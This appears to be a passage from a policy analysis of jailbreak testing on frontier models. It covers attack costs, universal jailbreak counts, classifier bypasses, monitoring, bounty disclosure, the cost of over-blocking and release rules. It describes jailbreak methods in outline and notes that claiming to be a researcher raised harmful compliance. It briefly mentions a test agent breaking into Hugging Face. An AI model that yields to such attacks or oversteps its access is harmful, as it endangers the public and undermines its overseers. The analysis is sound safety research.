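But these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the cost of building it and the labor of running it, so an amateur might spend much more. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the tools, the figures are useful only for comparing models.

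Several things make the effort of finding a jailbreak less of a barrier. Most of the techniques come from published papers, public code and online forums. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the most effective ones resemble social engineering more than a technical attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. When somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it without searching for their own until the developer fixes it.

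Hiding the search is harder than paying for it. FAR.AI's random search made 40,000 attempts per model in its first stage. That is about 630 attempts for each universal jailbreak it counted on Grok and 2,200 for each on Gemini (calculated). A developer that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing a customer who sends hundreds of requests about weapons.

### What other developers already do

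Timm and colleagues attribute the zero counts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defenses. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and responses. OpenAI followed in July with a layered system for ChatGPT Agent.

FAR.AI recommends combining such filters with monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal signals. Gleave's first choice is to have the model reason before it answers and to monitor that reasoning, because even a jailbroken model's reasoning tends to show what it is about to do. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard calls only for developers to use defenses that others already run and have described publicly.

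False negatives could undermine this part of the argument, because if the grader missed the jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, their defenses would only appear to work. For Anthropic, some evidence doesn't depend on FAR.AI's grader. Franco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stopped nearly all static attacks that disguise the request, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

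A competitor can't copy a year of work in a week, but Google and SpaceXAI have a start because both already defend biology well. They have yet to do the same in the other domains.

### Every model tested has had one

A larger problem with the argument is that it may count against every model. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and Davies, who leads the team, said the same in his talk. If all models have at least one, then under the rule that any universal jailbreak calls for improvement, the best-defended model and the worst get the same verdict. A government agency can't use the rule to choose between them, and a developer gets no credit for making attacks much harder.

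The time that experts need is more informative:

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models in the trends report | Biological | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | Cyber | Found in every round, sometimes within hours |
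| The strongest models, according to Gleave | Not specified | Weeks |

(The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 result from Penligent's account of the system card.)

Defenses have improved since the institute's early tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in May 2024, four leading models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the institute repeated simple attacks five times. But the improvement is uneven. Davies said his team needed about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others.

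Expert hours are a rough measure, though. Each figure describes one search by one team, and the team's tools improve over time, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger attack than six hours in 2025. An outsider would probably need much longer, because the institute has help that ordinary attackers lack. In its tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, it had models with some guardrails removed and could read the safety monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so that the team could attack the others separately.

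Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, show how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues studied, 15 came from Anthropic's bounty program (counted from their catalog). When they tried the whole set on 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's current classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of requests, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy.

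Automated testing doesn't remove the need for experts either. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per hour) to search for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch.

The objection therefore holds against the phrase "any non-zero number" if the phrase means that one universal jailbreak exists somewhere, but not against FAR.AI's finding. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks with a low-effort search of mostly public techniques that didn't adapt to the model, and the same variants produced no universal jailbreaks on two competing models. A jailbreak found that way is evidence that the developer hasn't applied defenses its competitors already use. If government experts need hours of new research to find a jailbreak, the safeguards still need work, but the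 developer may not yet know what to change.

### Three decision rules

The verdict also depends on the rule that a developer, customer or regulator applies. Three possible rules need different measurements:

| Rule | What it asks of the developer | What has to be accurate | What missed successes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known universal jailbreak | Fix every confirmed jailbreak and retest | Whether at least one variant is universal | Let a vulnerable model pass |
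| Minimum cost or time to find one | Make the search expensive or slow enough | The count, or the time that experts need | Make the search look too expensive |
| Safety case | Show that all the protections together keep the risk acceptably low | How well each protection works, including detection and patching | Make one protection look better than it is |

A rule of **no known universal jailbreak** doesn't need an accurate count, because one confirmed jailbreak breaks the rule whether there are 18 or 180. But the rule favors developers that test little and ignore reports, since they will know of few jailbreaks. It works only if someone outside the company is also looking for them.

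The developer also has to show that a fix works on more than the reported attack. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

New variants make a better retest than the old ones. In the random search, 1.8% of variants counted as universal on Gemini and 6.3% on Grok. If a patch had no effect, a new random sample of 165 variants on Gemini, or 47 on Grok, would contain no counted jailbreaks only about 5% of the time (calculated). Finding none would therefore be good evidence of improvement, provided the patch hadn't changed the style of the answers so that the grader misses more jailbreaks.

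Requiring **a minimum cost or time** distinguishes a model that can be jailbroken in 10 minutes from one that takes an expert all day. But if testers estimate the cost from a count of successful jailbreaks, that count must be accurate. FAR.AI rates a cost below $500 as "Weak" and one from $500 to $5,000 as "Moderate". It estimates that a universal cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $581, which is "Moderate". If the test missed one in seven of the working variants, and counting them lowered the cost in proportion, the correct figure would be about $498, which is "Weak".

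The threshold has to match what the expected attacker could spend. A lone amateur might give up at $5,000, but an organized group could easily spend $14,200, the highest cost that FAR.AI's method can currently establish. The threshold would also need regular revision, since better attack software makes every model cheaper to break. If the threshold is measured in expert time, the rule would have to specify the experts' skill and access and require several independent searches, because one team may get lucky.

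A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. A safety case can count protections that FAR.AI's test doesn't measure, such as account bans and investigations after the fact. OpenAI describes a system of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6: the model's own refusals, classifiers, offline detection, and stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

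Each protection needs its own evidence. In an example with invented figures, monitoring leads to a ban after 5% of harmful answers, so an attacker who wants 30 answers can expect 1.5 bans. If a new account costs $20, bans add only $30 to the attacker's costs, but if each ban forfeits a $500 deposit, they add $750. Gleave considers bans weak today because resellers make new accounts easy to get, so he suggests a minimum deposit.

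Fast patching can also multiply an attacker's costs by forcing them to keep finding new jailbreaks. If it costs $278 to find a jailbreak and the developer blocks each one after two weeks, an attacker with a six-month project needs 13 of them, which cost about $3,600 in total (calculated). The benefit disappears if the developer never learns which jailbreak the attacker is using.

A safety case needs accurate measurements of the whole system more than a count of universal jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on jailbreaks to make the answers worse. A safety case written by the developer also needs an outside reviewer, because the developer can be optimistic at many points in it.

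Rules that depend on small changes in the attack success rate are especially sensitive to grader errors. Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release if the rate for the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points. Suppose that half of the attacks on both the old and the new version truly succeed, but the new version writes in a style that lowers the grader's sensitivity from 76% to 70%. The measured rate then falls from 38% to 35%, although the model is no safer. If the true rate had instead risen by four points, the measured rate would have barely changed.

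### The cost of over-blocking

A developer can satisfy any of these rules by refusing more requests, but this also blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives 10 million legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones a day. A stricter filter stops 20 more of the malicious requests but raises the share of legitimate requests it blocks from 0.1% to 0.5%. It would block 40,000 more legitimate requests a day, or 2,000 for every additional malicious one it stops.

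Wide safety margins may be tolerable in biology. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. Most people can live with that nuisance. But in cybersecurity, malicious code often looks like ordinary code, and defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. When OpenAI investigated how one of its test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, closed models refused to help, so the investigators used an open-weight one.

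OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 improves security overall, because the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound as long as defenders install the fixes.

Trusting what users say about themselves is a poor way to reduce over-blocking, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. The models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases when users said they were terrorists, and in 16.9% when users said they were safety researchers. Verified access for professionals would be safer, though it takes more work and excludes people who can't or won't prove who they are.

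### Reporting jailbreaks to developers

A developer can fix a jailbreak only if somebody reports it to the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs or have no such program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

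The existing bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Researchers may therefore be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no such agreement and lets them tell other developers.

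Developers also grade the severity of jailbreak reports about their own models. Gleave says that a universal jailbreak can be a top priority for one developer while another replies that it is "not on our roadmap". A company has a reason to underrate flaws in its own product, which is a source of false negatives that validating an automated grader would not reveal. Anthropic and several partners have published a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but biology and chemistry need one too.

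Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year and limit secrecy to the time needed for a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade the reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. Software security has had a similar coordinating body since 1988. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, doesn't sell models but tests them for developers, so he isn't a neutral observer, though the proposal would also subject FAR.AI's findings to outside grading. A clearinghouse would make the rule against known universal jailbreaks much fairer, because a developer could no longer satisfy it by ignoring reports.

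### When to withhold a model

A model can need better safeguards without being too dangerous to release. FAR.AI's argument supports demanding better safeguards, but its report doesn't call for withdrawing Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Withholding a model also requires judging that its expected harm outweighs its benefits to legitimate users, and that keeping it off the market would prevent some of that harm.

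Tech Against Terrorism takes a stricter position. According to The National, it wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test. In its own test, 81 models gave a complete answer to a request and another 51 gave useful advice, so only two of the 134 passed, both provisionally. If this were the common test, the rule would have kept nearly all of them off the market. A release rule needs a threshold that good safeguards can meet, or developers and governments will ignore it.

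An attacker's alternatives matter too. Tech Against Terrorism also tested 13 open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. Withholding a hosted model would prevent little harm if one of these models is as capable, but could prevent a lot if the hosted model is far more capable. The UK AI Security Institute argues that even a temporary delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widespread.

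Capability can also justify treating two models differently, whatever their jailbreak counts. The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 over one alleged narrow jailbreak because it was concerned about what the model could do in cyberattacks. A weaker model might be less dangerous even with hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

Developers can delay or restrict a release instead of cancelling it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards and restricted its strongest cyber capabilities. A developer with a non-zero count could restrict only the affected domains while it fixes the failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the kind of blocking already in place for biology would be extended to detailed requests about chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Limits on cyber requests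 would need to be more selective, such as verified access for the most dangerous tasks, because blocking the whole subject would shut out too many defenders.
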